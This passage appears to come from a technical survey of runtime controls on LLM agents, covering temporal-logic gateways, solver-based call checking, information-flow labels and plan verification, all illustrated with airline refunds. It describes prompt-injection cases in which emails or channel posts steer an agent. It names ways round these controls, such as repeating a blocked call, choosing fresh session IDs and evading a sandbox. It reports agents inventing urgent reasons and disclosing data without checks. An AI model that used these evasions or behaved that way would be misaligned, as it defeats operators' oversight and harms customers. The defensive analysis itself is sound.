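The operators come from metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that the temporal operators carry time limits, and "first-order" means that variables can stand for data such as reservation numbers and amounts. Let *t*ᵢ be the time of event *i*. The two main operators have these definitions:

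- "Formerly within *w*, *p*" holds at event *i* if *p* holds at some event *j* ≤ *i* with *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *w*.
- "*p* since within *w* *q*" holds at event *i* if *q* holds at some event *j* ≤ *i* with *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ ≤ *w*, and *p* holds at every event after *j*, up to and including *i*.

Both operators look only backwards, so the gateway can always evaluate them when the request arrives.

Totals need a variable for the amount. The following rule closes the gap that let the agent send one customer five $200 vouchers:

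```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"SendVoucher",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum usd for (usd: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"SendVoucher"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.customer: context.input.customer,
          input.amount: usd
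        } && tp(pos)))) == spent
    && spent > 500
};
```

The `sum` runs over pairs of an amount and a position in the history. Without the position `pos`, two $200 vouchers would have the same value of `usd` and count only once. With `pos`, the totals after the first three requests are $200, $400 and $600, so the gateway denies the third. A compliance officer could probably read the Cedar rule for a single voucher, but this rule needs a programmer to read it.

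### One rule, event by event

Suppose a supervisor must approve each refund, and each approval covers one refund within an hour. The temporal condition on `IssueRefund` is:

```
!AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.id: context.input.id }
since within 1h
AgentCore::Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.id: context.input.id,
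    output.approved: true }
```

All events below concern reservation RES123. A separate rule permits the agent to ask for approval at any time.

| Time | Event | Latest unused approval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | `ApproveRefund` request | none | allow |
| 10:04 | `ApproveRefund` response: approved | 10:04 | |
| 10:05 | `IssueRefund` request | 10:04 | allow |
| 10:06 | `IssueRefund` response: paid | none | |
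| 10:07 | `IssueRefund` request | none | deny |
| 10:19 | `ApproveRefund` request | none | allow |
| 10:20 | `ApproveRefund` response: approved | 10:20 | |
| 11:25 | `IssueRefund` request | 10:20 | deny |

At 10:05 the approval is one minute old. The only event after it is the refund request, which is not a refund response, so the condition holds. At 10:07 the approval is still recent, but the payment at 10:06 came between the approval and the new request, so the condition fails. The supervisor's second approval allows another refund, but the agent waits 65 minutes, by which time the approval has expired.

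To evaluate this rule, an engine does not have to search the whole history. It can keep one time per reservation, *a*, and update it at each event:

- After an approval, set *a* to the current time.
- After a completed refund, delete *a*.
- After any other event, leave *a* unchanged.

The refund may go ahead if *a* exists and is at most an hour old. The latest approval is always the best candidate, because any earlier one is older and has at least as many events after it that could have used it up.

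If the refund tool pays the customer and then returns an error, the gateway records an `error` event instead of a `response`. The approval remains unused, and the agent can pay the customer again.

### Checking the call while the model writes it

Dogwood checks a call after the model proposes it, while Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, checks it during generation. In one of Agent-C's retail examples, a customer wanted to return a camera, and an agent supervised by a second model read and disclosed the order details without confirming the customer's identity. The Agent-C rule requires an earlier call to `find_user_id_by_email` that returned the order's owner. The trace does not contain the owner, so the developers of the shop's tools supply read-only functions that fetch such facts from the database.

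Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. A rule that every call of tool *P* needs an earlier call of tool *P*′ becomes:

∀t. (tool(t) = *P* ∧ φ₁) ⇒ ∃t′. (t′ < t ∧ tool(t′) = *P*′ ∧ φ₂)

Here φ₁ selects the calls of *P* that the rule covers, and φ₂ relates the two calls, for example by requiring the same reservation number. Let τ be a formula that describes the trace so far and the proposed call, and let Ψ be the specification. Agent-C uses the solver Z3 to check whether τ ∧ Ψ is satisfiable. The events in τ are fixed, but the solver may fill the later positions with any calls.

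For the proposed cancellation in run B, the check goes as follows:

1. The cancellation is at position 3, so the rule requires a passing flown check on RES123 at position 1 or 2.
2. Position 1 contains the reservation lookup, and position 2 contains the calculation of the booking's age.
3. Calls from position 4 onwards cannot help, so the formula is unsatisfiable and Agent-C discards the cancellation.

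In run A, the flown check at position 2 satisfies the rule.

Agent-C blocks a call only when no continuation of the trace can satisfy the specification, which is the same condition that defines a violation of a safety property. Requiring every continuation to satisfy it would be too strict. If a rule says that a refund must follow each cancellation, some continuation always omits the refund, so the agent could never cancel. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and calls the solver again. If a refund is still missing, the run ends with an error status, but Agent-C does not issue the refund.

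Agent-C handles a rejected call differently depending on the model. With an open-weight model, it can have the model write the tool's name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument. If the complete call breaks the specification, Agent-C goes back to the point before the tool's name and lets the model try again. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C discards the whole call and sends the prompt again, which uses more tokens. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message to the model's input.

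*Enforcing Temporal Constraints* proves that if the trace complies and Agent-C returns a tool call, the trace extended with that call also complies. The proof is short because the algorithm returns a call only after the solver has found the formula satisfiable. If the solver stops without an answer, Agent-C rejects the call. The guarantee assumes that no other process changes the tools' data in the meantime. This is a substantial assumption at an airline, where staff and customers change bookings all day.

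### One formula for scoring, gating and training

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses the same formulas for testing, enforcement and training. If a company writes its rules separately for each purpose, the three versions will eventually differ. The formulas are written in a first-order temporal logic over finite traces. For example, "every search must eventually lead to a citation" is G(search → F cite), where G means "always" and F means "eventually".

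For scoring, each rule has a weight, and a finished trace receives

score = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the airline gives the flown rule weight 3, the 24-hour rule weight 2 and the rule that a refund must follow each cancellation weight 1. Run A satisfies the airline's original two rules but ends without a refund, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. Run B also ends without a refund and omits the flown check, so it scores 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33.

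To gate a proposed call, AgentLTL adds it to the trace and checks the rules that an unfinished trace can already break. This would stop run B at the cancellation. AgentLTL leaves "eventually" rules until the end of the run. Under block-and-warn, one of its enforcement settings, an agent can get a blocked call through by repeating it with the same arguments.

During training, the score makes up half of the reward, and a correct final answer and similarity to a reference trace make up a quarter each. An agent that gets most of a procedure right receives a higher reward than one that gets nothing right, so the model can learn from partial progress. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, training on this reward also improved compliance with procedures not in the training set.

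A weighted score is better suited to training than to deciding whether to deploy an agent. Run B earned a third of the points despite making a forbidden and irreversible cancellation, and the logic doesn't determine how to choose the weights. In the benchmark, a program derived the rules for each task from a single correct trace. That works when a procedure has only one correct order, but an airline's policy usually allows several correct orders.

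### Rules bound to particular entities

A rule can require the right steps in the right order and still accept a check on the wrong thing. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, give the example of a company whose travel manual requires a distance check before any booking. They write the rule for an origin *x* and a destination *y*:

¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)

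W ("weak until") forbids bookings until the distance check occurs but, unlike ordinary "until", does not require the check to occur. The monitor tracks each route separately, so a check on Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. The manual also forbids flights on routes under 500 km, and without separate tracking, one short route would ban flights on every other route.

A Dogwood rule can also compare the reservation in an earlier event with the one in the current request. The rule's author has to remember to write this comparison, whereas in MENTOR the route is part of the proposition.

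The travel rules alone would allow an agent to check the distance and then stop, so Anand and colleagues add an obligation that the requested booking eventually succeed. They call an unmet obligation an open duty. The monitor refuses the agent's `done` call while a duty is open, up to a preset limit on the number of calls.

MENTOR converts the temporal rules into a game on a finite graph to decide what the agent should do next. The agent chooses a tool call, the environment chooses the result, and the game moves to a point that represents what the rules still require. Before any task begins, an algorithm marks which calls at each point are unsafe, meaning they lead unavoidably to a violation, and which are progressing, meaning they help meet an outstanding requirement. If the agent tries to book a train too early, it receives the rule it would have broken and the exact call it needs, `check_distance(origin="Toronto",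 destination="Chicago")`.

This advice addresses a problem Anand and colleagues observed with pure blocking, where agents repeatedly proposed the same blocked call. If MENTOR has access to the model's token probabilities, it can also set to zero the probability of tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raise the probability of tokens that make progress. Agent-C instead lets the model write a forbidden call and then discards it.

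A call's arguments need a separate check because the game covers only the choice of tool. The manual permits business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Unguarded agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR takes the reason from the traveller's request rather than from the agent's booking call, and uses an SMT solver to check the booking class against it.

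However, the travel request and some tool results are ordinary text, so a second model has to turn them into labels such as "urgent: false" or "at least 500 km". The verdict follows mechanically from the labels, but a wrong label can produce a wrong verdict. Anand and colleagues also exclude tasks in which the agent has to talk to people, so MENTOR in its present form would not suit the airline's customer service.

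### Contracts between agent and environment

If an agent issues a refund above the authorized limit, it may have ignored the limit, or the service that supplies the limit may have returned invalid data. Xiao and colleagues' system, ContrAgent, uses contracts to distinguish these cases. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. In this example, the assumption would be that the service provides valid authorization data, and the guarantee would be that the agent stays within the limit. These contracts cover a whole session, unlike ToolGate's, which cover one call and its result.

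During a run, a contract has one of three values:

- It is idle if the assumption has failed beyond repair.
- It has failed if the assumption may still hold but the agent has irreparably broken the guarantee.
- It is active in all other cases, including when the agent still has a duty to perform.

An operator can therefore tell whether to investigate the agent or the service. But an assumption that is too strict can excuse the agent's own violations. If it requires every tool to respond without error, one timeout anywhere in the session means the contract does not apply, whatever the agent did. The live monitor blocks events that break either an assumption or a guarantee. But when Xiao and colleagues score a finished trace, they do not fault the agent if an assumption failed.

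If a ContrAgent contract requires the agent to make a certain call next, the monitor rejects every other call until the agent makes the required one. If the contract only requires the call eventually, the monitor reminds the agent at the end of the session and marks the contract as failed if the agent never makes the call. The monitor stores what remains of each formula after every event, so the computation needed for each check does not grow with the length of the trace.

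Before deployment, ContrAgent also tests whether all contracts can be satisfied at once. If they cannot, it looks for the smallest sets that conflict, such as one contract that requires more than seven calls to a tool and another that allows at most five.

This test does not find every way rules can trap an agent. Suppose the airline has three rules: a refund must follow every cancellation, every refund needs an earlier approval, and the agent may not seek approval for a reservation it has already cancelled. An agent that never cancels anything satisfies all three, so they do not conflict. An agent that cancels without approval has not yet broken a rule, but it can no longer satisfy all three. A monitor like ContrAgent's, which follows each contract separately, would allow the cancellation and later have to block the refund. Agent-C gives the solver all the rules at once, so it would reject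 the cancellation. Writing the three rules as a single contract should make ContrAgent reject it too, although the monitor may detect the problem late because it reports a violation only when the remaining formula simplifies to "false".

### Storing and trusting the history

A rule over history needs a record of earlier events, and a wrong record leads to wrong decisions. InfoQ's list of what a Dogwood operator must provide includes trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage, consistent names for tools and fields, and strict separation between customers. The record can contain sensitive data, so somebody must also decide how long to keep it. Evaluation may take longer as the record grows. AWS offers the open-source interpreter for experiments, not for production use.

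According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the application that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. A rule that requires an earlier event, such as the flown rule, then becomes stricter, because the agent has to repeat the check. Rules that require an event's absence become looser. The voucher cap loosens because its total returns to zero, and so do count limits, cool-downs and mutual exclusions. AWS warns that a count limit is not a security control against callers who choose their own session identifiers.

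Even without an attacker, the voucher rule is probably weaker than the airline wants. A customer who opens two chats on the same day can receive $500 in each if each chat has its own session. The totals also reset when an administrator adds or updates a temporal rule, because AgentCore then invalidates the engine's active temporal sessions and each agent has to start again with an empty history.

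*Tether* (2026) addresses the reliability of the record itself. It combines a stateful policy engine with a sandbox that reconstructs the agent's actions from processes, files and network traffic. The sandbox could reveal actions that never pass through a gateway as tool calls. The developers verified parts of the policy engine with machine-checked proofs.

### Lost analysis, quotas and liveness

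Cedar's analysis tools also don't work on Dogwood's temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that a policy set with such conditions can no longer be formally analyzed, and that AWS created a separate language for this reason instead of extending Cedar.

The loss matters because rules over history can fail in new ways. For example, one administrator might permit refunds only after a cancellation, while another permits cancellations only after a refund. Each rule looks reasonable, but together they prevent the agent from ever doing either. Cedar's solver could find a similar contradiction between conditions on a single request. With Dogwood, the airline may not discover the conflict between its rules until customers complain.

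An airline could keep part of the assurance by putting temporal conditions only in `forbid` rules, which can only remove requests from the set that the gateway allows. If a solver proves that the plain Cedar rules never allow a refund above $1,000, the proof remains valid whatever temporal `forbid` rules the airline adds. A proof that the agent can still issue small refunds would no longer hold. AWS has since announced Greenlight, a service that uses automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate company policies (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*).

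AgentCore also sets quotas on temporal rules. AWS documents these:

| Quota | Limit |
|---|---|
| Temporal policies per policy engine | 25 |
| Temporal operators per policy | 3 |
| Longest time window | 24 hours |

The number of policies allowed is probably enough for many agents. Xiao and colleagues examined the written policies of three customer-service domains and found 37 rules that a program could check from tool names, arguments and call order, some of which would not need history. The time window is more restrictive. A ban on outside email after reading a confidential file lapses after a day, although the file may be just as confidential a week later.

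Dogwood cannot yet express that something must eventually happen. AWS plans to add such liveness properties, according to InfoQ, along with time windows tied to the calendar and rules for handovers and locks between agents. A gateway that only allows or denies calls cannot enforce liveness, so AWS will have to add some other mechanism. That mechanism could report unmet duties when a session closes, as ContrAgent does, but the application currently decides where a session ends. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can cause actions as well as suppress them. For the airline, such an enforcer could issue a missing refund, but it would need a rule for setting the amount, which AgentCore currently leaves to the model.

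## Rules on where data comes from and where it may go

An agent can make all the right tool calls in the right order and still refund the wrong amount. Suppose it looks up reservation RES123, which cost $300, and runs every check the airline requires. It then calls the refund tool with $480 because the model generated the wrong price instead of using the one in the reservation.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a common kind of leak. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager, but one of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The operator can't ban reading or sending email, because the task needs both. Banning outside email once the agent has read confidential data would stop the attack, but it would also block messages that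 contain nothing confidential.

Database controls run into the same difficulty. In an example from DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, an agent fills in an expenses table from a table of receipts. The agent has to read every receipt to find the deductible ones, so an access rule can't hide the others. A constraint on the expenses table doesn't help either, because it would have to refer to the category of the receipt behind each expense.

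Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs copy and combine the data, and checks them before an action takes effect.

### How labels combine

The provenance of a value is the record of where it came from. A confidentiality label states who may see the value, and an integrity label states whether someone untrusted could have influenced it. When a program combines two values, the result needs a label that respects both originals. The labels therefore form a lattice: they have an order, ⊑, from less to more restrictive, and any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. (A full lattice also has a greatest lower bound for any two labels, which these checks do not need.)

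| Label | Possible values | Join of two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | public ⊑ secret | secret if either is secret |
| Permitted readers | sets of people | the people in both sets |
| Integrity | trusted ⊑ untrusted | untrusted if either is untrusted |
| Possible writers | sets of people | the people in either set |

A value can carry several labels, and each kind combines separately.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who has also emailed Alex, is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. Suppose the company treats Priya's email as trusted and Marco's as untrusted.

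| Data | Permitted readers | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's email | Alex, Priya | trusted |
| Marco's email | Alex, Marco | untrusted |
| Reply drafted after reading both | Alex | untrusted |

Marco is not a permitted reader of the reply, so the policy engine refuses to send it. If Priya had copied Marco in, the permitted readers would be Alex and Marco, and the reply would pass this check.

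The reply's label depends on what the agent had read, regardless of what the reply contains, so the engine would also block "I'll get back to you next week" if the agent wrote it after reading Priya's email. Harmless replies can be blocked this way because the engine doesn't use a model to check whether a message reveals what the agent read.

Costa and colleagues build on two basic policies:

- Confidentiality: everyone who will receive the data must be a permitted reader of it.
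- Integrity: a consequential call must be trusted, so untrusted data may not have influenced the choice of tool or its arguments.

The confidentiality policy alone limits where the data can go, but an attacker can still steer the agent. The integrity policy alone lets the agent share confidential data if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it. But it would stop the agent from sending Marco any reply, because his email is untrusted. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is more lenient. It allows the post if the context is trusted or if every channel member may read the content. Otherwise, it requires a person's approval and lists the members who don't already have access to the content.

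### A refund that derives from the reservation

He and colleagues write the refund rule roughly like this:

∀c : refund. ∃c′ : get_reservation. c′.result ⇝ c.amount ∧ c′.id = c.id

The arrow ⇝ means "flows into". Every refund must have a lookup of the same reservation, and the refund amount must depend on the lookup's result.

To check the rule on a plan, their verifier records which tools contributed to each variable:

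1. `resv = get_reservation("RES123")` gives `resv` the tag `get_reservation`.
2. `fee = 50` gives `fee` no tag, because 50 is a constant.
3. `amount = resv.price - fee` gives `amount` the tags of both variables, which here means `get_reservation`.
4. `refund("RES123", amount)` satisfies the rule.

If step 3 were `amount = 250`, the amount would have no tag, so the refund would fail the check even though $250 is the right number.

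A simpler rule would require the amount to equal some value in an earlier result, but it is weaker because equal values can have different origins. The number 250 might also be the price of another booking, or the model might have generated it without a source. Matching also misses data that has changed form. If an agent summarises a confidential file in an email, the summary may not match any line of the file, even though all of its content came from there.

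The 24 airline rules that He and colleagues tested do not include the refund formula. They express data dependencies by matching. One rule requires compensation of either $100 or $50 per passenger, so an agent that guesses $100 for a party of two satisfies it.

Deriving the amount from the reservation does not guarantee that it is right either, since `resv.price * 10` also derives from the reservation. The verifier's tags name the tool and not the individual call, so a plan could look up RES123 and RES456 and then refund RES123 at the price of RES456. For a fixed calculation like this one, the airline would probably do better to have the refund tool compute the amount.

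### FIDES and data the model doesn't see

A program can follow variables through a plan written as code, but most agents read a tool's result as text and then write the arguments of the next call. If the model reads "$300" and writes `300`, the call doesn't show whether the model copied the number or invented it. To be safe, a tracker must treat everything the model writes as influenced by everything in its context, so a single untrusted email makes every later call untrusted.

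FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps such data out of the context. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context has, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to another tool, and FIDES substitutes the labelled content just before the policy check. Three tasks show how far this goes:

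- To forward three emails to a colleague, the model reads the emails into a variable and passes the variable to the messaging tool. It never sees the text.
- To send a summary of them, the model asks a second, isolated model to write it. The isolated model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
- To create a calendar event if an email asks for a meeting, the main model has to learn whether one does. It requests a yes-or-no answer from the isolated model and reads only that. The meeting details go from the isolated model to the calendar tool in a variable.

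An instruction hidden in an email can still produce an empty summary, but it can't make the main model call a different tool. In the calendar task, the attacker controls one bit of what the main model reads. FIDES can include the data type in the label, so a policy may allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would block untrusted text. But joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't show how many answers the model has read, and ten answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

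Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none with the checks on. However, they labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a company has no such list of attacks for its own data. The result is good evidence that the enforcement works with the right labels, but it doesn't show how easily a company could work out those labels.

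FIDES also controls only direct flows. If an agent messages a supplier whenever sales fall below a target, the supplier learns something about sales even if the message just says "hello". Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would rule out almost any publicly visible call after the agent has read something secret. *SPA* (2026) tracks some of these indirect flows by giving each step a label for the circumstances in which it runs. A step inside a loop over confidential records inherits the records' label, even if it doesn't use their contents.

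### CaMeL and plans written before the data arrives

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, has the model write the whole plan before it sees any untrusted data. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains, a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text when the plan requires it.

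Every value carries capabilities, which record its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

In one of their examples, the plan reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob a message about a meeting. An attacker who posts in the channel can't add a step to the plan, but can supply a false address for Bob. The capabilities are meant to catch this by recording that the address came from the channel.

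However, the check can't distinguish a false address from a real one. CaMeLoT, which adds further checks to CaMeL, ranks data sources from most to least trusted: literals in the plan, the user's input, tool outputs, and the quarantined model's answers. A derived value takes the rank of its least trusted input. One of CaMeLoT's sample rules forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. The plan to message Bob would fail under this rule even if nobody had tampered with the channel.

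### Tether and labels on files

FIDES and CaMeL rely on tools whose inputs and outputs are known. Coding agents run shell commands, and a command such as `python report.py` might read any file and contact any server. *Tether*, also from Google DeepMind, therefore runs each command in a sandbox first and determines what the command did.

The sandbox, Isolate, gives the command a temporary layer over the file system, so the command's changes do not reach the real files. Isolate records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system to open, read or write something) and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It then translates the record into 11 kinds of action. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, Isolate counts this as a copy, even if the content written has nothing to do with the content read. If a process reads a file and then contacts a server,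 Isolate counts this as an upload, and if the output goes to the terminal, where the agent sees it, Isolate counts this as a read. Tether keeps the changes and releases the requests only if the policy allows every action.

Tether's security state has three parts:

- The context taint, *T*, is the label of what the agent has seen.
- The privilege level is either user or administrator.
- The sensitivity map, σ, gives a label to each file and network address.

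Each action updates the state by a fixed rule. Reading file *f* changes *T* to *T* ⊔ σ(*f*), and writing to *f* from the agent's context changes σ(*f*) to σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*. Copying *f* to *g* gives *g* the label of *f*, combined with a label for *g*'s directory, and leaves *T* unchanged because the agent has not read the content.

A rule names an action and a condition on the state:

```
rule no_private_upload : on uploadNet(file, host)
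  if (Taint ⊔ σ[file, content]) ⊑ Public
     ∨ host ∈ ApprovedHosts
  then allow else deny "private data"
```

In *Tether*'s running example, a company's inventory is sensitive and a status report is public. The agent uploads the report to an outside site, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads the file again.

| Command | Inferred action | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
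|---|---|---|---|
| `curl` with the report | upload | public | allow |
| `cp` inventory to report | copy | sensitive | allow |
| the same `curl` command | upload | sensitive | deny |

As with the cancellations in runs A and B, no rule on a single call can distinguish the two uploads. A Dogwood rule over the history could look for the copy, but it would need a separate pattern for each possible chain of copies through temporary files. With three copy-like actions and chains of up to four steps, that is 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and none of them would catch a five-step chain. In Tether, each copy keeps the label, so one rule is enough.

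The developers wrote the policy engine in the proof assistant Lean and proved four general properties. Adding permissive rules to a policy cannot override a denial, no other rule can bypass a policy that the author marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves the security state unchanged. They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy used in their experiments, all of which hold for sequences of any length. One is that secret data never reaches a host outside the local network.

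The proofs start from the inferred actions, so they don't help if Isolate fails to detect a copy. The developers tested Isolate with randomly generated chains of file operations and with an agent told to evade it. The agent's success rate fell from 40 percent to zero over three versions, as the developers closed gaps such as hard links, which give one file a second name.

On recorded runs from two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and stopped 4.7 percent of 1,590 harmless runs. These figures exclude runs with actions that Tether can't model, such as database queries. They also exclude attacks that involve no forbidden data flow, such as putting malicious code in a file the agent may edit. The developers refined the policy on benchmark runs, so the false alarm rate could be higher on new work.

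### When labels spread

The main objection to labels is that they spread until the agent can do almost nothing. If the agent in the inventory example prints the file to its terminal, its context becomes sensitive, and the upload rule then blocks it from sending any file, even a public one, to an unapproved host. A search through the whole disk opens secret files even if it prints nothing from them, and such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) simulated systems of different sizes with different allocations of tools. Size and tool allocation strongly affected how far labels spread, but no design fully prevented the loss of useful work.

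One reply is to use finer labels. According to *AgentKernel* (2026), a single label for the whole session misses nothing but is impractical for interactive agents. Labeling each item in the agent's memory is much more usable, but the system must work out which sources support which item, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries. DAPLab's *GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how strongly the inputs influence the output, which would replace a yes-or-no label with a graded one.

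Another reply is to allow exceptions, though the guarantee then depends on how sound those exceptions are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends two long-established kinds: declassification, which permits a specific release of confidential data, and endorsement, which lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. A person can approve each exception, as in Microsoft's Teams policy.

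Hiding data in variables seems the best of these replies because it gives up the least protection, but it only works when the model can do its job without reading the data. The airline's agent has to read what the customer writes. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, which makes sense for an assistant that works for its user, but an airline's customer may be trying to get an undeserved refund. If the airline labels customers' messages as untrusted, the integrity policy blocks every cancellation they ask for. If it labels them as trusted, the labels don't stop a customer who lies, and the airline has to rely on rules about the reservation itself.

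### Who assigns the labels

Someone also has to choose the initial labels. Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, though they note that people may have shared it more widely. GitHub's tool server labels everything from a private repository as private and trusted, so an instruction that an insider plants there counts as trusted. Microsoft offers a gateway for other servers, but for each tool an engineer must describe the output format, write a function that passes labels from arguments to results, and choose or write a policy.

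Drawing on hazard analysis, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes making labels for capabilities, confidentiality and trust a required part of the tool interface. *APPA* (2026) instead accepts both labelled and unlabelled tools, so a company can add labels gradually. Microsoft suggests cautious defaults that treat results from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted and results from tools that require a login as private. These defaults reduce the work of labelling, but they also make labels spread faster.

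A lenient default can instead miss leaks. Tether's benchmark policy treats any file that matches no labelling pattern as public and trusted. A password in a file with an unexpected name could therefore leave the company without breaking any rule, and all seven proofs would still hold.

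## Checking a whole plan before the agent acts

A monitor that enforces rules on single calls, history or data flow checks one proposed call at a time, so it can correctly block a call when an earlier permitted call has already made the task impossible. In the retail policy that Barres and colleagues print, an agent may change the items in a pending order only once, and afterwards it can neither change nor cancel the order. Suppose a customer wants a different shirt and a different lamp, and the agent changes the shirt first. A monitor with the once-only rule allows that change and blocks the later call to change the lamp, but by then no permitted call can get the customer the right lamp. The written policy tells the agent to collect all the items into a list before it makes the call, but a monitor that checks only tool calls has no record that the customer also asked for a lamp, so it can't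 detect that changing the shirt alone is a mistake.

Mistakes in state-changing calls are also more strongly associated with failure than mistakes in read-only calls. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared agents' runs on τ-bench with successful reference runs. In the airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing call cut the odds of success by 87 to 96 percent, depending on the model. For read-only calls, the reduction was 4 to 19 percent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because the benchmark scores runs by the final state of the database, which an extra lookup doesn't change.

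A monitor also can't make an agent take a required step, as the refund rule showed. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested a gate that refuses cancelled steps, steps with missing prerequisites and unauthorised repeats, but does nothing when the agent omits a required step.

One remedy is to keep the monitor but work out in advance which calls lead to dead ends. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) model a workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which marks stand for things such as unused approvals, and each action uses up some marks and produces others. From the net, an algorithm computes a supervisor that keeps the agent out of forbidden positions and is "nonblocking", meaning that from every position the agent can reach, some permitted sequence of actions finishes the task. If the shop's net included the customer's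 list, the supervisor could block a call that changed only the shirt while the lamp was still on the list.

The supervisor can't refuse tool results or human decisions, so it has to allow for all of them. For an agent that releases software, Gu and Zhu found that a safe release needs a step the supervisor can still refuse after the rollout starts. Otherwise the release could go live after an incident had frozen all releases. The method requires a finite model of the workflow, which can become exponentially large. It guarantees only that a route to the finish exists, and the agent may not take it.

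The other remedy is to make the agent write down its plan and to check the plan before the agent acts. Meijer (2025), in *Guardians of the Agents*, argues that no tool should run until a verifier has approved the whole workflow, much as Java checks a program's bytecode before executing it. Schneider's limit on monitors does not apply to such a verifier. Schneider excluded tools that analyse a program's text, because they have information about what the program might do next, and called it an open question how much power this information adds.

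### Soteria's plans

If a company sets its workflows in advance, it can check them once. *Agentproof* (2026) takes the workflow graphs defined in agent frameworks and checks, before deployment, which steps an agent can reach and in what order. An agent that composes a new plan for each request needs a new check each time. Soteria, a system built by He and colleagues, checks each new plan.

In Soteria, a model writes the plan in a small language that resembles Python. The plan is a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may store the result in a variable. A transition can also have a guard, a condition on the variables that must be true before the agent may take that transition. A terminal state is either accepting, which means the agent has completed the task, or halting, which means it cannot safely continue.

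The following plan is for the request "Cancel reservation RES123", slightly simplified from the one that He and colleagues use as their example:

```
LOOKUP:       resv = get_reservation(rid)      -> CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    hrs = hours_since_booking(rid)   -> CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES:  if hrs <= 24                     -> DO_CANCEL
              otherwise                        -> NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    res = cancel(rid)                -> DONE

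accepting: DONE      halting: NOT_PERMITTED
```

It looks sensible, and it enforces the 24-hour rule. It also leaves out the flown check.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier has to cover every run the plan allows, without any real booking to look at. So it gives each state *s* a formula Σ(*s*), the symbolic state, which describes all the values the variables could have when the agent reaches *s*. For a transition from *s* to *s*′ with guard *g*, the verifier takes Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* and adds what the tool's postcondition guarantees about the result.

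| State | What holds on arrival |
|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `rid` is a valid reservation number. |
| `CHECK_AGE` | In addition, `resv` is the record of that reservation. |
| `CHECK_RULES` | In addition, `hrs` is the age of the booking. |
| `DO_CANCEL` | In addition, `hrs` ≤ 24. |
| `NOT_PERMITTED` | As at `CHECK_RULES`, and `hrs` > 24. |
| `DONE` | As at `DO_CANCEL`, and the reservation is cancelled. |

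If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". Under the airline's full policy, for example, the agent could also reach `DO_CANCEL` if the ticket is business class. In that state, the verifier could then assume only that the booking is recent or the ticket is business class.

Soteria turns three requirements into formulas and passes them to Dafny, an automated program verifier.

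- **Contracts.** Every tool call must meet its precondition *P*, so Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P* has to hold. The cancellation needs a valid reservation number, which the plan has had from the start.
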